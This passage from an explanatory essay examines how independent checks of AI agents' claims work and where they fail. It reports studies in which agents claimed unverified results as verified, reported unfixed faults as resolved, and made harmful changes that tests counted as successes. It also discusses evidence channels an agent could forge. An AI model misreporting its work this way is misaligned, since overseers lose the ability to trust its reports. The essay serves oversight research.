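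The evidence these verifiers shared with the other agents was often enough to reveal the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

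A second reader of the same record could therefore have helped in many of these runs by noticing what the first had ignored. In the other 27, the record contained no such contradiction, and a second reader would probably have needed evidence from elsewhere. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often a careful reader would also find apparent contradictions in successful runs. Claude, a language model, did all the labeling, and the study didn't include a human check of how consistent the labels are. In the runs that had earlier human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

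The agent may also be able to influence the evidence that the second check uses. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) argue in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* that a check is only as trustworthy as the channel carrying the value that decides its result. If the agent can edit the refunds table, the second check should query the payment company instead.

### When both checks follow the same specification

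The airline could avoid using language models in the check. One programmer writes the refund tool, and another writes the program that checks it in a different programming language. Both work from a policy document that says to refund "the fare difference" but omits the service charge. Both programs therefore return the same wrong refund, $686, every time.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. They study what an agent should do when a tool times out and the agent can't tell whether the action went through. If the payment company doesn't answer a refund request, sending another may pay the customer twice, while giving up may leave her unpaid. Their system lists every situation consistent with what it has observed, and allows an action only if it would break no new rules in any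 of them.

In the main test, two small models each worked through 29 simulated cases, once with a planner's advice and once without. They reached a certified safe completion in 30 of 58 attempts with advice and 9 of 58 without it. A separate Python program then replayed all 116 attempts, and all of them passed. The original system was written in JavaScript, and the replay program used none of its code for choosing actions or deciding whether a goal had been met. In validation tests, the replay program rejected forged completions, altered costs and missing late effects.

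This is good evidence against ordinary programming errors in the original system. But Zhu and colleagues state that the second program is not independent of the written specification that both follow. Suppose the specification says a refund request always takes effect within ten minutes, when it can take an hour. After ten minutes, the first program would treat the request as failed and allow another, and the replay would confirm that this was safe. Zhu and colleagues also gave their system a deliberately wrong description of how repeated attempts behave, to test whether it would detect observations that contradicted the description. They point out that such a test provides no evidence about mistakes that no observation reveals.

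An ambiguous specification can cause shared errors, just as a wrong one can. In the repeat of the interceptor experiment, Ron and colleagues found that the document didn't specify how to measure an angle. The two natural readings are mathematically equivalent, but the specification's rounding rule made them give different results near a threshold. A clearer document would have fixed this problem, but it might not have prevented the geometric mistake about circles in most of the faulty programs, because the specification was already clear there and the task was hard.

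### Which remedies have been tested?

#### A different model

Nogueira and colleagues ran the most direct test of changing the model, although they tested groups of programs that vote rather than referees that check agents. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured how much of that improvement the vote achieved.

| What the five programs had in common | Share of the possible gain achieved | Share achieved when this varied |
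|---|---|---|
| The model | 24% | 44% |
| The programming language | 37% | 44% |
| The style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model nearly doubled the benefit of voting, while changing the prompt barely affected it. A referee that uses the agent's own model and is told to "be skeptical" may therefore share most of the agent's mistakes. Training the same model again may not make its errors independent either. In one test from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

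The single-model groups were still more reliable overall, solving 94% of problems compared with 91% for the mixed groups. This is presumably because strong models wrote more of the programs in the single-model groups. A different model is not necessarily a better checker if it is also weaker.

The tradeoff depends on how accurate the referee is as well as how similar. Let *a* and *e* be the error rates of the agent and the referee, and φ the correlation between their errors. Then

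chance that both are wrong = *ae* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*e*(1 − *e*)).

For 1,000 refund claims from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, with invented values for the referee, this gives:

| Referee | Error rate | Correlation with the agent | False claims accepted (of 100) | True claims rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 10% | 0.4 | 46 | 54 |
| Different model, equally accurate | 10% | 0.1 | 19 | 81 |
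| Different model, less accurate | 20% | 0.1 | 32 | 168 |

The less accurate referee still accepts fewer false claims than the similar referee, but it raises three times as many false alarms. Even the equally accurate referee raises more false alarms than the similar one, because it makes the same total number of errors but fewer of them on false claims.

#### A different kind of evidence

Shi and colleagues compared judges with and without access to the agent's environment while keeping the judge model the same. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of new evidence. Access usually reduced errors, but many remained.

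Wang and colleagues also asked which controls could have caught the errors in their 95 failed runs. They used a model to estimate this. It found that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the errors in 74% of the runs, and a fresh check of the environment in 43%. Nobody reran the agents with either control in place. These figures don't show that reading is better than querying, because most of the tasks involved answering questions or writing programs. In 92 runs no agent touched a shared or outside system, so a query had less to find than it would in an airline's database.

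#### A deterministic check

A fixed program gives the same verdict however confidently the agent writes, but that verdict can still reflect the misunderstandings of whoever wrote the program. All the interceptor programs were deterministic, and 18 of the agent-written ones shared a fault.

A fixed set of tests can also be too small. Those 18 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests in that experiment because a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests. Tests aimed at nearly straight lines of points would have been more likely to expose it, but the test author would have had to think of that case.

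#### Conditions written without the agent's account

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* writes its conditions this way, but its published gains are for the whole design, so they don't show how much this step contributes. Wang and colleagues used a model to estimate that requirements fixed before the work began could have affected 67% of the failed runs, but they didn't test this either.

The referee also needs to derive its conditions from the user's original request. In 13 of the 95 runs, the error occurred before the work started, usually because a manager agent passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task. A referee that derived its conditions from that version would have approved a good answer to the wrong question. If the original request is ambiguous, the referee may need to ask the user what she meant.

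#### Measuring what remains

An airline can estimate the remaining dependence by having people check a random sample of the agent's refund claims, including ones the referee accepted, and calculating the share of the agent's own false claims that the referee accepted. Planted errors are a poor substitute when the agent and the referee use similar models, because a tester who changes $686 to $68.60 creates a mistake that neither model is likely to make.

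## Which claims can a re-query not settle?

Even a referee that shares none of the agent's mistakes, runs its own queries and always reads the results correctly could not settle some claims. The state may have changed since the agent acted, or the claim may concern something that no query can return.

### Repairs that last one second

If an agent moves a customer to flight 208 at 14:05, queries at 14:06 and 14:30 may return different flights, and both results may be correct. Timing matters even more for claims that a fault is fixed, because the fault can come back.

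In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to an hour to repair faults in running business software, such as a messaging service, while simulated users kept sending requests. In a stress-test version of one database task, an outside program that the agent couldn't reach restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 17 runs of this version, the agent reported the fault as resolved 11 times and unresolved 6 times. Checks on the running system rejected all 11 false reports. On the original task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

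Before each false report, the agent wrote a test record to the database, and the write succeeded just before the fault returned. A referee that ran the same single test at the same moment would have accepted the claim.

Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted correct repair passes the checks on each of the benchmark's 20 tasks, so the referee did not catch all 11 simply by rejecting everything. The stress test used one agent configuration and an artificial fault, so it provides little evidence of how often agents make this mistake.

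### How long and how often should a referee look?

The fault in the stress test presumably stayed in place once the agent stopped repairing it, so a referee would have found it with a single check a few seconds later. Faults that come and go are harder to catch.

Suppose a booking service stalls for five seconds in every minute. One check at a random moment has a 1 in 12 chance of landing in a stall. Twelve checks can do much better, but only if the referee spaces them well:

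| When the referee makes its 12 checks | Chance of catching the stall |
|---|---|
| Exactly one minute apart | 8% |
| At random times | 65% |
| Every five seconds for one minute | 100% |

Checks one minute apart always fall at the same point in the cycle, so all 12 reveal no more than one would. To be sure of catching a regular fault, the referee must keep checking for at least one full cycle, with gaps no longer than the fault lasts.

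No length of watch is guaranteed to catch an irregular fault. If a fault strikes at random, on average once every *m* minutes, the chance of missing it during a watch of *L* minutes is e^(−*L*/*m*). For a fault that strikes every ten minutes on average, that chance is 74% for a three-minute watch and 5% for a 30-minute watch. Fu and colleagues watch each system for three minutes under continued traffic, which can support the claim that the service worked during those three minutes, but not that the fault is gone for good.

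A referee can test whether a change survives a disruption by causing one deliberately. The checks in *Incident-Arena* restart the affected service or repeat the event that triggered the fault, then look again. In about 40% of the failed runs, a change that was in place when the agent finished did not survive this test. The method works only for events that the designers thought of.

A re-query can also run too soon. In 340 runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution and passed the safety checks, but the service had not recovered. In some of these runs, a restart was still in progress or a backlog was still clearing, so the agent could truthfully say it had applied the fix, but not yet that the service was back to normal. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that waiting longer would not have repaired.

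### When somebody else undoes the work

Suppose the customer switches back to her old flight herself at 14:20. A referee that checks at 14:30 finds the old flight and rejects the agent's claim, even though the agent did what it reported.

In the stress test, an outside program also undid the agent's work, but there the rejection was right because the user needed a working database. The cases differ because "I moved the reservation" is about what happened at 14:05, while "the fault is resolved" is about the present and, by implication, the near future.

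The airline's referee could settle the first kind of claim from a change history that records the time and account for each change. Without a history, it could check once right after the agent finishes and again later. A claim that passes the first check and fails the second probably describes work that somebody undid or that didn't last. The referee should abstain if the system overwrites old values and its first check is late.

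### Claims too vague to check

A referee can't check a claim like "I improved the refund process" by re-querying, because the claim doesn't specify where to look or what the referee should find there, unlike "Refunds above $500 now need a second approval."

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, tried to verify fixes that a coordinating account had announced on AITRAP, an online platform for AI agents. They found 18 distinct fixes among 179 announcements. Ten concerned changes to the code, and the other eight concerned the system's behavior, which reading the source code can't confirm.

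Two of the ten announcements lacked a file, a description specific enough to search for, or both. A stranger could not have verified them, but both fixes were in the code. A vague claim may well be true, so the referee should ask the agent to restate it instead of rejecting it.

The other eight announcements were specific enough, and four of them failed the main check, which looked for the promised protection in the file that the announcement named. The paper therefore reports that 40% of the ten claims failed. Its own breakdown supports a weaker conclusion:

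- In two cases, the protection was in a different file.
- In one, it was in a file with the right name, in a folder outside the search.
- In one, the protection was within the searched folders after all, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce the original failure.

The study therefore doesn't establish that any of the ten fixes was missing, but it shows how a wrong address in a claim or an overly narrow search can produce a false alarm.

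Another of its checks seems to have the order of events reversed. It required the file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement, and three claims failed. But an agent that repairs a file and then announces the repair will normally have modified the file before the announcement.

With only ten claims, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would also be wide, from 12% to 74%, even if all four failures were real. Lei and Lei point out that the ten are all the code claims on the platform, not a sample, but that doesn't help predict what another agent will do. The paper also discloses that its human author operates the announcing account, so it is unclear how much we can learn about AI agents from the claims.

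### When only the requester knows what counts as done

A customer asks for "a sensible alternative" to her canceled flight, and the agent reports that it has booked one, leaving at 6 a.m. Re-querying the airline's records can confirm the seat and the price, but not whether the flight is a sensible alternative, because the records don't show that she would rather travel a day later than get up at three.

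Requests for software have the same gap when developers expect things they haven't written down. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, in which each request builds on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests from the original projects represented the requester's standard. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, and often failed because they had built on a mistake they hadn't noticed.

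To check whether a second model could notice such mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, still accepted 77% of the wrong work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of it but rejected 58% of the correct work.

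Access to the running code helped so little partly because the reviewers also had to work out what a correct program should do. When four models wrote tests from the written request alone, the original developers' correct code passed all of a model's tests only 30% to 56% of the time.

Cuadron and Gupta conclude that only the person who wrote the request can judge the result, but I think their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. According to three models, each written request covered everything the hidden tests required, so a better reviewer might have found many of the errors. The errors were also ones that an agent had already overlooked once, which makes them harder to find than average. And the hidden tests measure the work against a fixed standard, which may differ from what a real user wants.

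The requester can still help without explaining the problem. In one experiment, the agent received one message saying that its work had failed verification, but not why. Five models then repaired between 29% and 45% of their failures in one attempt. The next table compares this message with others.

| | GPT-5.6, same conversation | Kimi K3, same conversation | Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation |
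|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bare rejection | 30% | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| Repeated bare rejections (up to eight in the same conversation, four in a new one) | 54% | 59% | 29% | 14% |
| One rejection that names the failed tests | 46% | 47% | 45% | 37% |

Telling an agent only that its work was rejected is much less effective when the agent no longer has the conversation in which it did the work. Naming the failed tests makes up for most of that loss. A referee that relays the customer's complaint should therefore include the reason ("too early in the morning") as well as the verdict.

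These rejections were always correct, whereas a real customer may complain about good work. When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra received false rejections in the same conversation, the work still passed after about 98% of their needless repairs. In new conversations, the models broke working code more often.

### Was it a good decision?

A customer can be happy with her flight even if the agent overlooked a better one. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, separates claims of this kind from claims about rules and records. The example is an investment program, without a language model, that divides money among ten assets each month in a simulated market. Each claim about the program gets its own verdict:

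| Claim | Verdict | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The portfolios obeyed the rules, such as at most 25% in one asset (feasibility) | Supported | Only for the runs tested |
| The calculated portfolio can be traced to a logged calculation (provenance) | Supported | A later step adjusts the portfolio, and the log doesn't cover the result |
| The built-in check certifies that the decisions were good | Unsupported | The check doesn't measure the right quantity |

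The built-in check compared each actual loss with the program's estimate of its average loss in the worst 5% of cases. One month's loss can't show whether that average is right, since an ordinary month reveals little about how bad the worst months would be. Alzahrani notes that a score could test the estimate if it also evaluated where the worst 5% begins. The claim lacked support because the program used the wrong test.

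Alzahrani then disabled the quality check in five simulated histories. The portfolios still complied with the rules, the log was intact, and the largest drop in value was 9.9%, the smallest for any attack tested. Nobody could tell from the reported results that the check was off.

The simulation does allow a direct test of quality, because it records market conditions that a real investor can't see. At comparable risk, the program did slightly worse than the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios, while a strategy that knew the market conditions did clearly better. An airline has no record of how the trip would have gone on the flights the agent didn't choose.

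Outcomes alone are weak evidence of whether an agent is good. Suppose a good agent's choices turn out well 60% of the time and a poor agent's 40%. Each good outcome multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 1.5, and each bad one divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a referee needs eight more good outcomes than bad ones to be 95% sure that the agent is good. A good agent would take about 40 decisions to build that lead, and the record would still be evidence about the agent in general rather than about this customer's flight.

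A referee can check more of a claim if the agent states its criterion. "The best flight" is hard to check, but "the cheapest nonstop flight that arrives before noon" can be checked with just the fares at the time of booking. The customer again has to judge whether that was the right criterion.

### Actions that leave no trace

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured how much the final state leaves out by comparing two judges that looked for harm done by agents. One read the transcript, and the other inspected the system with read-only tools and never saw the transcript.

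Of 127 real harms, both judges caught 66, the state judge alone caught 33, the transcript judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. In eight of the ten that only the transcript judge caught, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left the system unchanged.

Two of the harms that both judges missed show other limits of checking the final state. In one, the agent had deleted files, and the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. An inventory from before the run would have solved this. In the other, the effect had not yet appeared when the judge looked, so a later check might have found it.

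Flagging a run if either judge found harm caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the transcript judge alone and 78% for the state judge alone. A single judge given both kinds of evidence did less well. In one set of tests, it made about half as many tool calls as the state judge and missed more harms. Flagging a run when either judge objects also adds false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge raised 6 and the state judge raised 14.

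Actions that an agent reports, such as "I called the hotel" or "I read the fare rules before answering", may also leave nothing in the final state. Besides the transcript, another party may have a record of them, such as the phone company's call log or the document server's access log. If the agent reports "I considered three other flights", there may be no record anywhere.

Claims that the agent did *not* do something can be just as hard to settle. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a test in which agents made 20 harmful changes to business records. The task's own database checks counted 18 of the runs with these changes as successes, because they checked only whether an incident had been reopened and whether a planned change was still at the right stage. The agents had altered other fields, such as descriptions and closing notes. One unexpected change refutes "I changed nothing else",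 but to confirm that claim, a referee would have to compare everything the agent could have changed.

### Checks that change the system

Some checks would settle a claim but do damage. The verifier instructions in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) forbid any change to the work under review and confine test programs to a temporary folder. If the verifier can't run the decisive check, it must report the work as "unverified" and explain why.

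Under the same instructions, the verifier should also try out interactive features, for example by clicking "submit", and confirm that something changes. On a live booking page, that click could buy a ticket. Even reading can interfere, since opening an email that the agent says it left unread may mark it as read.

A copy of the system avoids most of these problems. Fu and colleagues can restart services freely because every run has its own temporary system, whereas a restart at a real airline would interrupt service to its customers. In Yin and colleagues' study, the model that carried out the exchange itself to build its checker did no harm because the shop was a test. In a real shop, it would have made a second exchange.

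To check an agent's claim that it issued a refund, a referee should look up the payment rather than repeat the request. Many payment services accept a unique key with each request, so that repeating the request with the same key doesn't pay twice. But if the original request never arrived, the repeat would issue the refund, and the check would make the agent's false claim true. If the payment company offers no way to look up the payment, the referee should leave the claim open.

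For some claims, the only direct test is the event they are about. An airline can restore a backup on spare machines, but a successful restore doesn't show that the live system would recover unless the two systems are sufficiently alike.

### Which re-query suits which claim?

| Type of claim | Example | Suitable re-query | What stays unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | "Your seat is 14C" | Read the record from a source the agent can't falsify | Whether the record will change later |
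| A change by the agent | "I moved you to flight 208" | Compare the state before and after, and read the change history | Who made the change, if the system keeps no history |
| A lasting repair | "The booking service is fixed" | Watch under normal traffic, then restart a copy | Rare faults and triggers that nobody thought of |
| No other changes | "I changed nothing else" | Compare everything the agent could have altered | Damage outside the comparison, and changes by others |
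| Content of a source | "Clause 4 allows a refund" | Read the clause | Whether the source itself is right |
| Result of a procedure | "All tests pass" | Run the procedure again in a copy | Whether the procedure tests the right thing |
| A past action | "I called the hotel" | Check a log that someone else keeps | Actions that nobody recorded, including what the agent considered |
| A vague claim | "I improved the refund process" | Ask the agent to name the change and where to find it | Everything, until the agent restates the claim |
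| The requester's own standard | "I found a sensible alternative" | Check the stated requirements, then ask the requester | Preferences that the requester hasn't expressed |
| Quality of a decision | "This is the best flight" | Check the rules and any stated criterion, using the options available at the time | What would have happened with another choice |
| An irreversible action | "I refunded $686" | Look up the payment with the payment company, without sending it again | Whether it went through, if no lookup is possible |
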